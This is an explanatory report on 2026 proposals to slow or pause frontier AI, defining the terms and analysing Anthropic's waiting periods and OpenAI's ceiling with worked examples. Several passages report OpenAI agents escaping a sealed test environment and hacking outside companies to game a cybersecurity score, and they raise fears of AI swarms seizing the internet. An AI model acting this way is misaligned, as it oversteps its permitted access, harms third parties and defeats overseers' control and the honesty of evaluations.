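# Would a coordinated AI slowdown reduce the pace of progress or halt it, and what would each mean for ordinary people?

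## What drives AI progress and why many now want it slower

A coordinated AI slowdown is an agreement among the organisations that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, known as frontier AI, to improve them more slowly than they otherwise would. A few companies do most of this work, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google and xAI. In 2026, leaders of all four endorsed a slower pace, and more than a thousand employees of frontier developers asked for the means to bring one about. Some proposals would only slow the rate at which AI improves, while others would stop new training altogether, either for a while or with no end date.

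### How AI systems get better

Training creates or improves an AI model. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes two stages of training for large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and developers track its "loss", a measure of how badly it predicts. In reinforcement learning, developers reward good results to teach the model to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful and honest assistant. Developers can interrupt training, as OpenAI did with its own models in July 2026 after a security breach, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

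Inference means running a finished model. Every chatbot answer requires it, and so does the work of AI agents, which are models that use tools such as a code editor or a web browser to carry out multi-step tasks. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, a Reuters story carried by KSL.

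Both activities use compute, the computing power of large numbers of specialised chips. It is often measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's filing for its stock market listing, puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

AI progress comes both from more chips and from algorithmic progress, which is improvement in methods that lets the same compute produce a more capable model. The two multiply, so twice the chips with methods twice as efficient do the work of four times the chips. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic article by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, gives a small example. With each new release, the company gives its model a program that trains a small AI system and asks for the fastest version that still gives correct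 results. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The 52-fold figure depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against treating it as the speed-up of a real training run.

That test is also a narrow case of automated AI research, in which AI systems work on improving AI systems. A broader case came in April 2026, when Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was based on the gap between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using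 roughly $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

### Why automated research changed the debate

As long as people do AI research, the supply of skilled researchers limits its pace. Once AI does a large part of the work, each better model speeds up the development of the next. *RSI Is the New AGI* recounts that the mathematician I. J. Good described this possibility in 1965 and argued that a machine able to improve its own design could rapidly surpass human intelligence. In the full version, now called recursive self-improvement, each AI system builds a better successor with little or no human guidance. Progress could then accelerate without any further human decision to speed it up, which is why a debate about distant risks became one about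 the next year or two.

However, the steps that still depend on people limit how much the loop can speed up research. If AI made nine-tenths of a research project instantaneous and left the last tenth at human speed, the whole project would go at most ten times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it because Claude produces so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

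The most detailed public figures on how much AI contributes to its own development come from Anthropic. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reported from the stock market filing that the share had reached 90% by October. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of research as a whole. As of August, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development and collaborated with people on more than 90% of it, but did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

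*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work in July, up from under 1% in February. To measure this, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude graded the result on a six-level scale from the nonprofit Epoch AI. The scale runs from no AI involvement to AI working without human intervention. One level below the top, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. Grading by a company's own model is not a reliable measure of the exact share, but grading errors are unlikely to explain such a large increase.

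AI can do a large share of the work without greatly speeding it up, and Anthropic's estimates of the gain shrink as the measure gets closer to actual progress. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without any AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said it did not yet believe its research was going even twice as fast as it would without AI.

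An outside check followed in November. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, in large part because of help from AI (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). This need not conflict with the August statement. Anthropic compared its research with and without AI, whereas METR compared one year with the last, and a company can also speed up by buying chips and hiring people. The estimate is also uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of this evidence allowed several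 plausible readings.

People still choose which problems to work on and notice when an approach is failing. Anthropic also tested its models on this, using 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone down a wrong path. Each model saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step, and another Claude, which knew how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong move, the models won only about 20% of the time. So the models have become good at catching human mistakes but remain well short of good human judgement. If that gap closes, very little of the research loop will need people.

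### Calls to slow down, from 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who founded xAI the same year. No leading laboratory paused, and every major developer went on to train models far more powerful than GPT-4. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a 22-word warning that AI posed a risk of human extinction (*Top AI researchers and CEOs warn against 'risk of extinction'*), but it did not call for any work to stop.

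Three years later the pressure came from inside the industry. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had broken out of a sealed test environment and got onto the internet. They hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. The breach led OpenAI to pause training. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", Axios reported.

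A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading laboratories published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). More than 1,200 people had signed it by the following day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and the count later reached 1,386. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They are not yet asking anyone to slow down. They argue that society may need the option to buy time, that competitive pressure will keep any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the means of slowing down together do not exist.

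In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, the company's alignment science lead, echoed the warning. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within 24 hours, according to *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a Council on Foreign Relations interview with Connor Martin, one of its fellows. Amodei proposed embedded outside evaluators, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to embed outside evaluators too.

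### The reasons on each side

The reason people give most often for slowing AI is loss of control. Martin argues that if models become more capable than the people who train them, those people can no longer control them, and OpenAI's escaped agents gave this worry a concrete example. Another reason is misuse. That September, Anthropic reported that users in unnamed countries had tried to use Claude for research that could help build biological weapons.

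Economists have a separate concern. On 13 July, more than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates warned of a transformation that could be larger and far faster than the Industrial Revolution, according to a summary of their statement, *We Must Act Now*, by the law firm CMS (2026). They asked governments and businesses to prepare, rather than asking developers to slow down. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist known for his scepticism about AI's effect on productivity, told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that AI would likely displace 10% of jobs within a decade.

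People also want slower progress to allow time to build safeguards. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work, KSL reported. The company calls this count conservative because it classified work as capability work if it served safety and capability equally.

The most politically influential objection to a slowdown is competition with China. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the White House does not want the United States to lose its lead and that President Trump has pushed back against the calls to slow down. Anthropic concedes that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it simply lets the least cautious developers catch up. A slowdown would also delay any medical or scientific advances that better systems would have produced.

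Some observers suspect that AI companies' talk of self-improving AI is partly marketing. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, saw "some marketing" in Anthropic's June article alongside "a lot of very sincere beliefs". But the same companies stand to lose a great deal from an actual slowdown. AI stocks fell in the days after Amodei's essay. Mowshowitz interprets the October filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own, and that its core business plan is to complete the self-improvement loop its chief executive wants to restrain.

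It is unclear what people calling for slower AI progress want, because their requests differ. The 2023 letter asked for a stop of a minimum length on AI above a stated level. The employees asked in July 2026 for a way to slow development that somebody might use later. Amodei wants to go from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". Martin thinks many in the industry regard an indefinite pause as impractical because they believe someone will eventually build whatever can be built.

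It is also unclear how much of this would reach people outside the laboratories. Even with fully automated research, Anthropic expects slower processes to set the pace that most people feel. For example, learning what a drug does over decades of use would still take decades. Are those who want slower AI progress asking for a reduced pace or a halt? What would ordinary people notice in their work, income or medical care in either case?

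## Slowing, pausing and halting: what each term means

Most of the people who called for slower AI in 2026 spoke of "pacing" it, which could mean either slowing or halting. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, uses the word for anything that delays AI reaching a given level of capability, which would include both a one-week delay and a permanent ban. Amodei (2026) writes in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what the word means, so opponents accuse supporters of wanting things they don't.

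In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) already counted three different things as slowing down: lowering the overall speed of progress, moving effort from riskier work to other work, and halting whole categories of work until researchers are confident that the work is safe.

### Six changes to one curve

The terms are easier to keep apart on a graph with time along the bottom and the capability of the best existing AI model up the side. The default path is the curve that progress would follow without an agreement to slow it.

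Under a slowdown, AI capability keeps improving, but more slowly than it otherwise would. A one-off delay makes every later model arrive late by the same amount, and progress afterwards is as fast as before. A pause stops progress until a stated date or until a stated condition is met, while a halt stops it with no set end. A capability ceiling is an agreed maximum level, which may stay fixed or rise in steps, and progress below it can go at any speed. In a rollback, capability falls because developers withdraw their best models or governments take away the chips that run them.

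Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI capability starts at 1 and doubles every 4 months on the default path, every 12 months under a slowdown and never under a halt. After three years, it reaches 512 on the default path (nine doublings) and 8 under a slowdown (three doublings), and stays at 1 under a halt. The table adds the other arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the curve does | Level after 3 years | When it reaches 512 |
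| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default path | Doubles every 4 months | 512 | 3 years |
| One-off delay of 4 months | Default path, 4 months late | 256 | 3 years 4 months |
| Pause of 1 year | Flat for a year, otherwise default speed | 64 | 4 years |
| Slowdown | Doubles every 12 months | 8 | 9 years |
| Fixed ceiling at 8 | Default speed for a year, then flat | 8 | Not while the ceiling holds |
| Halt | Flat from the start | 1 | Not while the halt lasts |
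| Rollback | Falls | Below 1 | Not without a restart |

One way to make these levels concrete is to measure capability by the length of the tasks a model can finish, counted in the time a person would need. Fist and Khan, in *should we pace ai self improvement*, cite METR figures in which this length doubles about every seven months. If the best model starts with one-hour tasks, after three years it can finish tasks that take about three months of full-time work on the default path, one working day under the slowdown, and still one hour under the halt.

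A slowdown differs from a delay because its lag behind the default path keeps growing. After a four-month delay, every later level arrives four months late. Under the slowdown, level 2 arrives eight months late, level 8 two years late and level 512 six years late. A pause followed by a return to the default speed has the same effect on later dates as a one-off delay of equal length.

Delaying one activity may barely slow overall AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a six-week delay to a pretraining run, such as Anthropic's, pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if other research carries on, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. A lasting restriction would cause a longer delay. If companies had to wait 60 to 90 days before using each improved model for AI research, he projects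 that full automation of that research would come about two months later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about three and a half to five months later. Both projections are medians of wide ranges.

In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, discusses Plan A, the group's proposal for a US–China agreement to slow AI. If the agreement collapsed, governments would destroy the computing hardware built since it began. But he says nobody can really uninvent an algorithm. A rollback can therefore reduce the number of running copies of an AI system more readily than it can reduce what each copy can do.

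### Five things that move at different speeds

The curve shows only the capability of the best model. Four other quantities matter to anyone outside the laboratories, and each can speed up or stop separately: the inputs to training, such as chips, data and research effort; the public release of models; diffusion (the spread of existing AI into workplaces, services and homes); and economic change (shifts in output, jobs and prices).

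AI capability and the inputs used to build it need not grow together. If governments banned new data centres but left research alone, better algorithms would keep raising capability on the same chips. The researcher Tom Davidson has proposed something close to this, and Kokotajlo calls it a reasonable alternative to his own Plan A. Under Plan A, data centres would multiply for several years while the capability of the best model stayed the same.

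Slowing the release of models is also different from slowing research. According to Fist and Khan, AI companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before the public gets them. A company could lengthen that delay without slowing its research.

Use of AI can also grow because research slows. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) describe an example company that spends 64% of its compute on making its models more capable and 19% on serving customers. Their proposal would cut the research share to 19% and raise the customers' share to 51%, so the models would improve more slowly while customers had far more computing power to draw on. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a regulator that wants more compute for safety research and can take it from either customers or capability research.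 New capabilities arrive later if the compute comes from capability research, but their dates don't change if it comes from customers.

To include diffusion in the three-curve example, we can assume that the number of running copies of AI doubles every year in all three cases. After three years, every world has eight times as many copies, so more AI is at work even in the halted world, though no copy is better than those at the start. The copies are at level 8 in the slowed world and level 512 in the default world. Equal growth in copies is a simplification, since people would probably find more uses for better models and pay for more of them.

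Kokotajlo guesses that if AI progress stopped completely today, the next 20 years would still bring a change comparable to the internet, because people have barely begun to explore what existing models can do. He claims that once AI matches the best human experts, each new copy is in effect another worker, and the supply of these workers could double once or twice a year. The economy could then grow extremely fast even if AI stopped improving. This depends on AI that nobody has yet built, and on robots for the physical jobs.

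Different worries therefore call for slowing different things. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof argues that job losses depend more on how intensively firms deploy AI than on how fast the best model improves. For unemployment, the blogger proposes a tax on deployment that rises with the system's capability, and for loss of control, limits on research compute. A government could adopt either policy without the other.

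### Slower than what?

What counts as "slow" depends on the baseline, and people in this debate use at least two: today's pace, and the pace AI would reach if nobody intervened. thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing pausing to braking a car and pacing to declining to attach a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles per hour. Dean Ball, who signed the July letter from AI employees and others, wants a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate".

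Amodei's warning that progress "will still seem fast" under a slowdown makes sense if AI progress is about to accelerate. Samuel Hammond, also quoted there, expects fully automated AI research to produce at least one jump a day of a size that used to take three to six months. If an agreement cut that speed by 90%, there would still be one such jump every ten days, roughly 9 to 18 times as fast as before. Hammond's forecast is extreme, but a milder one leads to a similar result. If progress is about to become four times faster and an agreement halves that speed, it will still be twice as fast as today.

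Plan A's supporters also measure a slowdown against a default in which AI progress accelerates. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year" (*First look*, Axios, 2026). That would be a roughly tenfold slowdown, but a decade that ended in superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at virtually every intellectual task, would still be unlike any decade so far.

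It is harder to establish whether the default path is accelerating. Fist and Khan found mixed signals over the summer. Anthropic's own figures suggested that its Mythos models had started a steeper trend, but an independent capability index from Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August. METR later found a speed-up at Anthropic, which is evidence of acceleration in at least one company. Once an agreement takes effect, researchers can no longer observe the default path and can only model it.

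Because of this uncertainty, the same rule could slow progress a little or a lot. One option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written the week after the July letter, would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow progress a great deal if AI is about to speed up its own development dramatically, and much less if it isn't. The project thinks sceptics of runaway progress might accept the rule for that reason.

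### Cases that strain the definitions

A ceiling that rises every year is a slowdown if it rises slowly enough. In the numerical example, a ceiling of 2 in the first year, 4 in the second and 8 in the third rises in steps to the same end point as the slowdown. A ceiling that starts at 8 and rises eightfold each year has no effect, because capability grows eightfold a year by default. If each rise depends on passing a safety test rather than on a date, every step is a pause, and the last one becomes a halt if nobody can pass the test. Under Plan A, for example, the pause can continue indefinitely if researchers cannot work out how to make more capable AI reliably pursue the goals people intend.

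A ban on training that leaves existing models in use halts capability growth but lets diffusion continue. Capability might still rise slightly, because firms could build better software around old models. The AI Futures Project considers a simple version of the ban, in which companies must spend all their compute on serving customers. It warns that engineers would keep making models cheaper to run and that companies might stockpile training data beforehand. Both would help companies progress faster once the ban ended.

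If a company builds better models and keeps them to itself, customers experience something like a pause, even though progress in capability has not slowed. Fist and Khan worry that a widening gap between a company's internal and public models would give it a large advantage over everybody else, for example in hacking or persuasion. The nine-month rule could reverse the gap, since the public might be using a model before its developer could use it for AI research.

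Plan A is a slowdown that ends in a pause. Kokotajlo says that "in some sense it's not actually a pause, and in some sense it is". He means that it stops one activity, the use of AI to automate AI research as fast as possible, while capability keeps rising at roughly the pace of the past two decades. A pause in the ordinary sense comes in the mid-2030s, when AI reaches the level of the best human experts and capability stops there for some years, though copies and output keep multiplying throughout. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* puts the arrival of superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2030, so by that measure alone the plan is a ten-year delay. These descriptions are all correct because they refer to different quantities or different years.

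### When to brake, and how firmly

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody would have known how to use the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying those dangers in them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models show many of the relevant failures, and he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. In 2022, Grace had recorded a version of this argument, in which developers would get as close to dangerous AI as possible, then stop and do the safety work.

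A critical window, as felipecalerof uses the term, is a range of capability in which preparation does the most good but the serious danger has not yet begun. Suppose that in the example the window runs from level 64 to level 512, which the default path crosses in one year. A two-year pause at level 1 postpones that year without lengthening it. Slowing to one doubling a year inside the window also delays reaching level 512 by two years, but it extends the time in the window from one year to three.

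The early pause may do harm. While training stops, chips keep improving and researchers keep finding better methods, so the next training run is cheaper and can be much larger. This stored-up potential is called an overhang. When the pause ends, progress is faster than it otherwise would have been, and if the catching-up happens inside the window, the window is shorter than it would be without a pause. The effect is uncertain, and felipecalerof concedes that a slowdown of several years would also reduce demand for chips, so hardware would improve more slowly.

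In theory, a pause inside the window still works as well as a slowdown there, but nobody knows where the window begins. This is the main reason felipecalerof prefers limits that officials can tighten or loosen as evidence comes in, such as a cap on research compute that rises over time or a tax with a variable rate. Caps are better suited to sudden harms, and taxes to gradual ones. Officials could use the same adjustable limit to slow or pause development, and the best course might be to slow down on the way into the window, pause there, and then move on slowly.

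The AI Futures Project agrees that extra time is worth more late in the process, when moving too fast is more dangerous and better AI systems are available to help with safety research. It notes that a rule fixing the share of compute for research would put most of the extra time at lower levels of capability, where it is worth less. But waiting for the ideal moment is also risky. By the time everyone agrees that AI has reached the chosen trigger, it may have passed more dangerous ones, or the government may have changed its mind. An early, mild slowdown would also give officials practice. In August the group was confident only that aggressive limits should begin once AI can fully automate software engineering, and its members disagreed about starting immediately. By November Lifland wrote that companies should begin as soon as possible.

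In Gan's model, extra safety work could achieve much of what people hope to get from extra time. In one version, Gan assumes that AI developed at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers that to 51%, which is within one percentage point of the result of the best rule he tested that also slows capability research. The result depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured at that scale.

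Adjustable limits are also harder to run than a complete stop. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes the ability to hold AI development back from the ability to judge how risky it is. A complete stop mainly requires the first, while a limit that changes with the risk requires both and gives companies a reason to dispute every judgement.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against one popular kind of adjustable limit, under which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. He compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, with brakes that may work less well than the driver expects. Nobody yet knows how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors would have to rely on contested judgements under heavy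 pressure to let development continue. He expects companies to carry on as before, with the auditors' approval.

The industry's record gives him some support. In a letter that thezvi reprints, Senator Bernie Sanders reminded the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their companies had each promised to stop or delay development if the danger outran their safeguards. He argued that the danger had now done so and that the companies had not stopped. OpenAI had just declared that a model called Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold. It locked the model down and added precautions, but its chief executive still meant to release Astra soon.

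An all-or-nothing stop may also break down, only more abruptly. Kokotajlo objects to shutting down AI development mainly because the agreement probably would not last, and progress would then resume at full speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls even a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants to slow down for what he calls the "most treacherous stretch". In his reply to that essay, Lifland instead proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate an international slowdown. Research would resume only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as competition with China allowed.

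Limits that an auditor can check by counting, such as a share of compute or a waiting period in days, avoid much of Westover's objection, though they track the danger less closely. The case for a complete stop is strongest where adjustment cannot work. felipecalerof accepts that a pause could be right if harm arrives suddenly at some capability level, if there is no warning of where that level is, or if preparing for the harm takes more time than any slowdown could provide.

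## Limits that AI companies and governments have proposed

None of the limits that AI companies and the US government proposed in 2026 would halt AI development, and most do not bind anyone yet. Anthropic has promised two short delays and asked for a law imposing longer ones. OpenAI wants its competitors to agree on a maximum level of capability. Albert Wenger, a venture investor, wants the United States and China to limit how many data centres they build. The White House has an accord with six companies, but it covers safety controls, not the speed of development.

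| Proposal | What it limits | Who is bound | Status | Effect on the best model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | The start of one pretraining run | Anthropic | Promise, under way | One-off delay |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | Anthropic | Promise, as an experiment | Slight slowdown |
| Amodei's 60- to 90-day wait | The same | All US frontier developers | Request for a law | Slowdown |
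| OpenAI's common limits | Capability, judged mainly by how well a model predicts text | Every developer that agrees | Request, with no number yet | Ceiling that rises in steps |
| Wenger's cap | New data-centre capacity | The United States and China | Request | Slowdown |
| White House Accord | Nothing about pace | Six companies | Voluntary promise | None directly |

### Amodei's two essays

Amodei gave two reasons in September for wanting a slower pace. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that the OpenAI agents that broke out in July had attacked targets unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over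 the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Amodei's plan has three steps, which can happen in any order. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the access that its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, although compliance would be hard to verify. Anthropic committed itself only to giving evaluators this access, and Amodei is asking others to help with the rest. He considers evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace, though they don't slow anything down themselves.

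Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the companies should not set the pace. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them and threatens large fines. He also doubts that evaluators could stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator who earned a fifth of an employee's pay would eventually apply for a job there, while one who earned the same would depend on the company's own funders. He thinks the arrangement would resemble the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron. He grants that all three steps could be good ideas, but says they also happen to suit Anthropic, which can revise them whenever they get in its way.

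By November Amodei was asking for much of the government force that Karpf had found missing. His second essay outlines a law with five elements:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test frontier models.
- Embedded evaluators would become compulsory.
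- A speed limit would restrict how soon a company could use a new model to help build the next one.
- The law would also pace the frontier more generally. Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, whereas Lifland would rather cap the compute that companies spend on research.

The government could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. States could pass stricter laws in most areas. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that companies should stay liable for harm even when they comply with the law. Such a law would address Karpf's complaint about enforcement, but not his complaint about who is drafting the rules. Until it passes, Anthropic can withdraw any promise it has made.

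The speed limit is the most specific of the five. Amodei proposes that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but he does not want to forbid the small ways companies have used AI to improve AI for years, such as having it write code that filters training data.

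Anthropic has adopted a shorter version. After training each model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will delay it further if its safety and security work isn't far enough along by then. No incident prompted this. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that staff used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in Anthropic's internal systems.

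Amodei still rejects a halt. Besides the danger from authoritarian states, he cites AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building AI if it no longer believed that. Lifland takes him to mean that a slowdown within the United States could be enough to make the risk very small, and disagrees. Lifland expects the safety research to take many years, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. If he is right, a slowdown in the United States alone would use up the lead before the research was finished.

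### One delay or a repeated wait

The earlier example, in which capability doubles every four months by default, shows how Anthropic's two promises differ. Suppose for now that all progress stops while a company waits. Six weeks is about 0.345 of a doubling time, so capability at every later date is 21% lower than it would have been without the wait (2^(−0.345) ≈ 0.79). After the wait, growth resumes at the same rate as before.

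A 14-day wait in every four-month cycle stretches the cycle from about 122 days to 136. Capability then doubles every 4.5 months, so its growth rate is about a tenth lower. Each generation of models adds two weeks to the lag. After three generations the lag is six weeks, the same as with the single delay, and after that it is longer.

| Arrangement | Doubling time | Level after 1 year | Level after 3 years |
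| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default path | 4 months | 8 | 512 |
| One six-week delay | 4 months | 6.3 | 403 |
| 14-day wait each cycle | 4.5 months | 6.5 | 269 |
| 60-day wait each cycle | 6 months | 4.0 | 65 |
| 90-day wait each cycle | 7 months | 3.3 | 36 |

These figures overstate the effect, probably by a lot, because research doesn't stop. During a new model's 14-day wait, the staff and the previous model can continue doing research. While pretraining is delayed, the company can still improve its methods and reinforcement learning. This is why Lifland's model gave a lag of only two or three days. In the example, that would leave capability 1 to 2% below the old path, rather than 21%.

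The 14-day wait does better in Lifland's model. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would arrive roughly two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work roughly four weeks later. The delay depends heavily on which models have to wait. For the longer 60- to 90-day period, Lifland generously assumes that the rule covers every incremental improvement, but a company that improved its model in many small steps could argue that no single step was significant enough to count.

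A waiting period also slows progress more when research is faster. If AI shortened the cycle from four months to one, a 14-day wait would lower the growth rate by nearly a third, and a 60-day wait by two-thirds. As long as each generation is needed to build the next, a 60-day wait allows at most about six generations a year, and a 14-day wait at most about 26, however fast the research goes. A wait would therefore slow progress only weakly at today's pace and more strongly in the runaway case that Amodei fears, but 26 generations a year would still be extraordinarily fast.

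Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the offer is hopelessly inadequate. In September he had compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only safe thing is to stop the car. After the second essay he decided that 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50, which makes the cut about 6%, close to the tenth in the example. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off, so waits of 14 days each would add up to 12 weeks.

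David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that companies are already free to slow down. Anthropic has just shown that they are. But a company that slows down alone mostly changes who is in front, and affects overall progress less than a coordinated slowdown would. According to Lotz, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the nearest competitor is two weeks behind, a six-week delay by the leader postpones the best model in the world by two weeks at most. To postpone it by six weeks, both companies have to wait, and Amodei says that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

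### OpenAI's ceiling and the dispute over perplexity

OpenAI has proposed a capability ceiling that would rise in steps. In September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, urged "extreme caution" and said he expected AI companies to slow down voluntarily, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). On 22 November he proposed a way to measure the ceiling. Eight days later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out the general idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

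They want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people's own abilities grow. Both men also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, so they are not asking for a halt.

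They suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A lower number is better. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, the loss is the average of −ln(p) over the whole text, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options.

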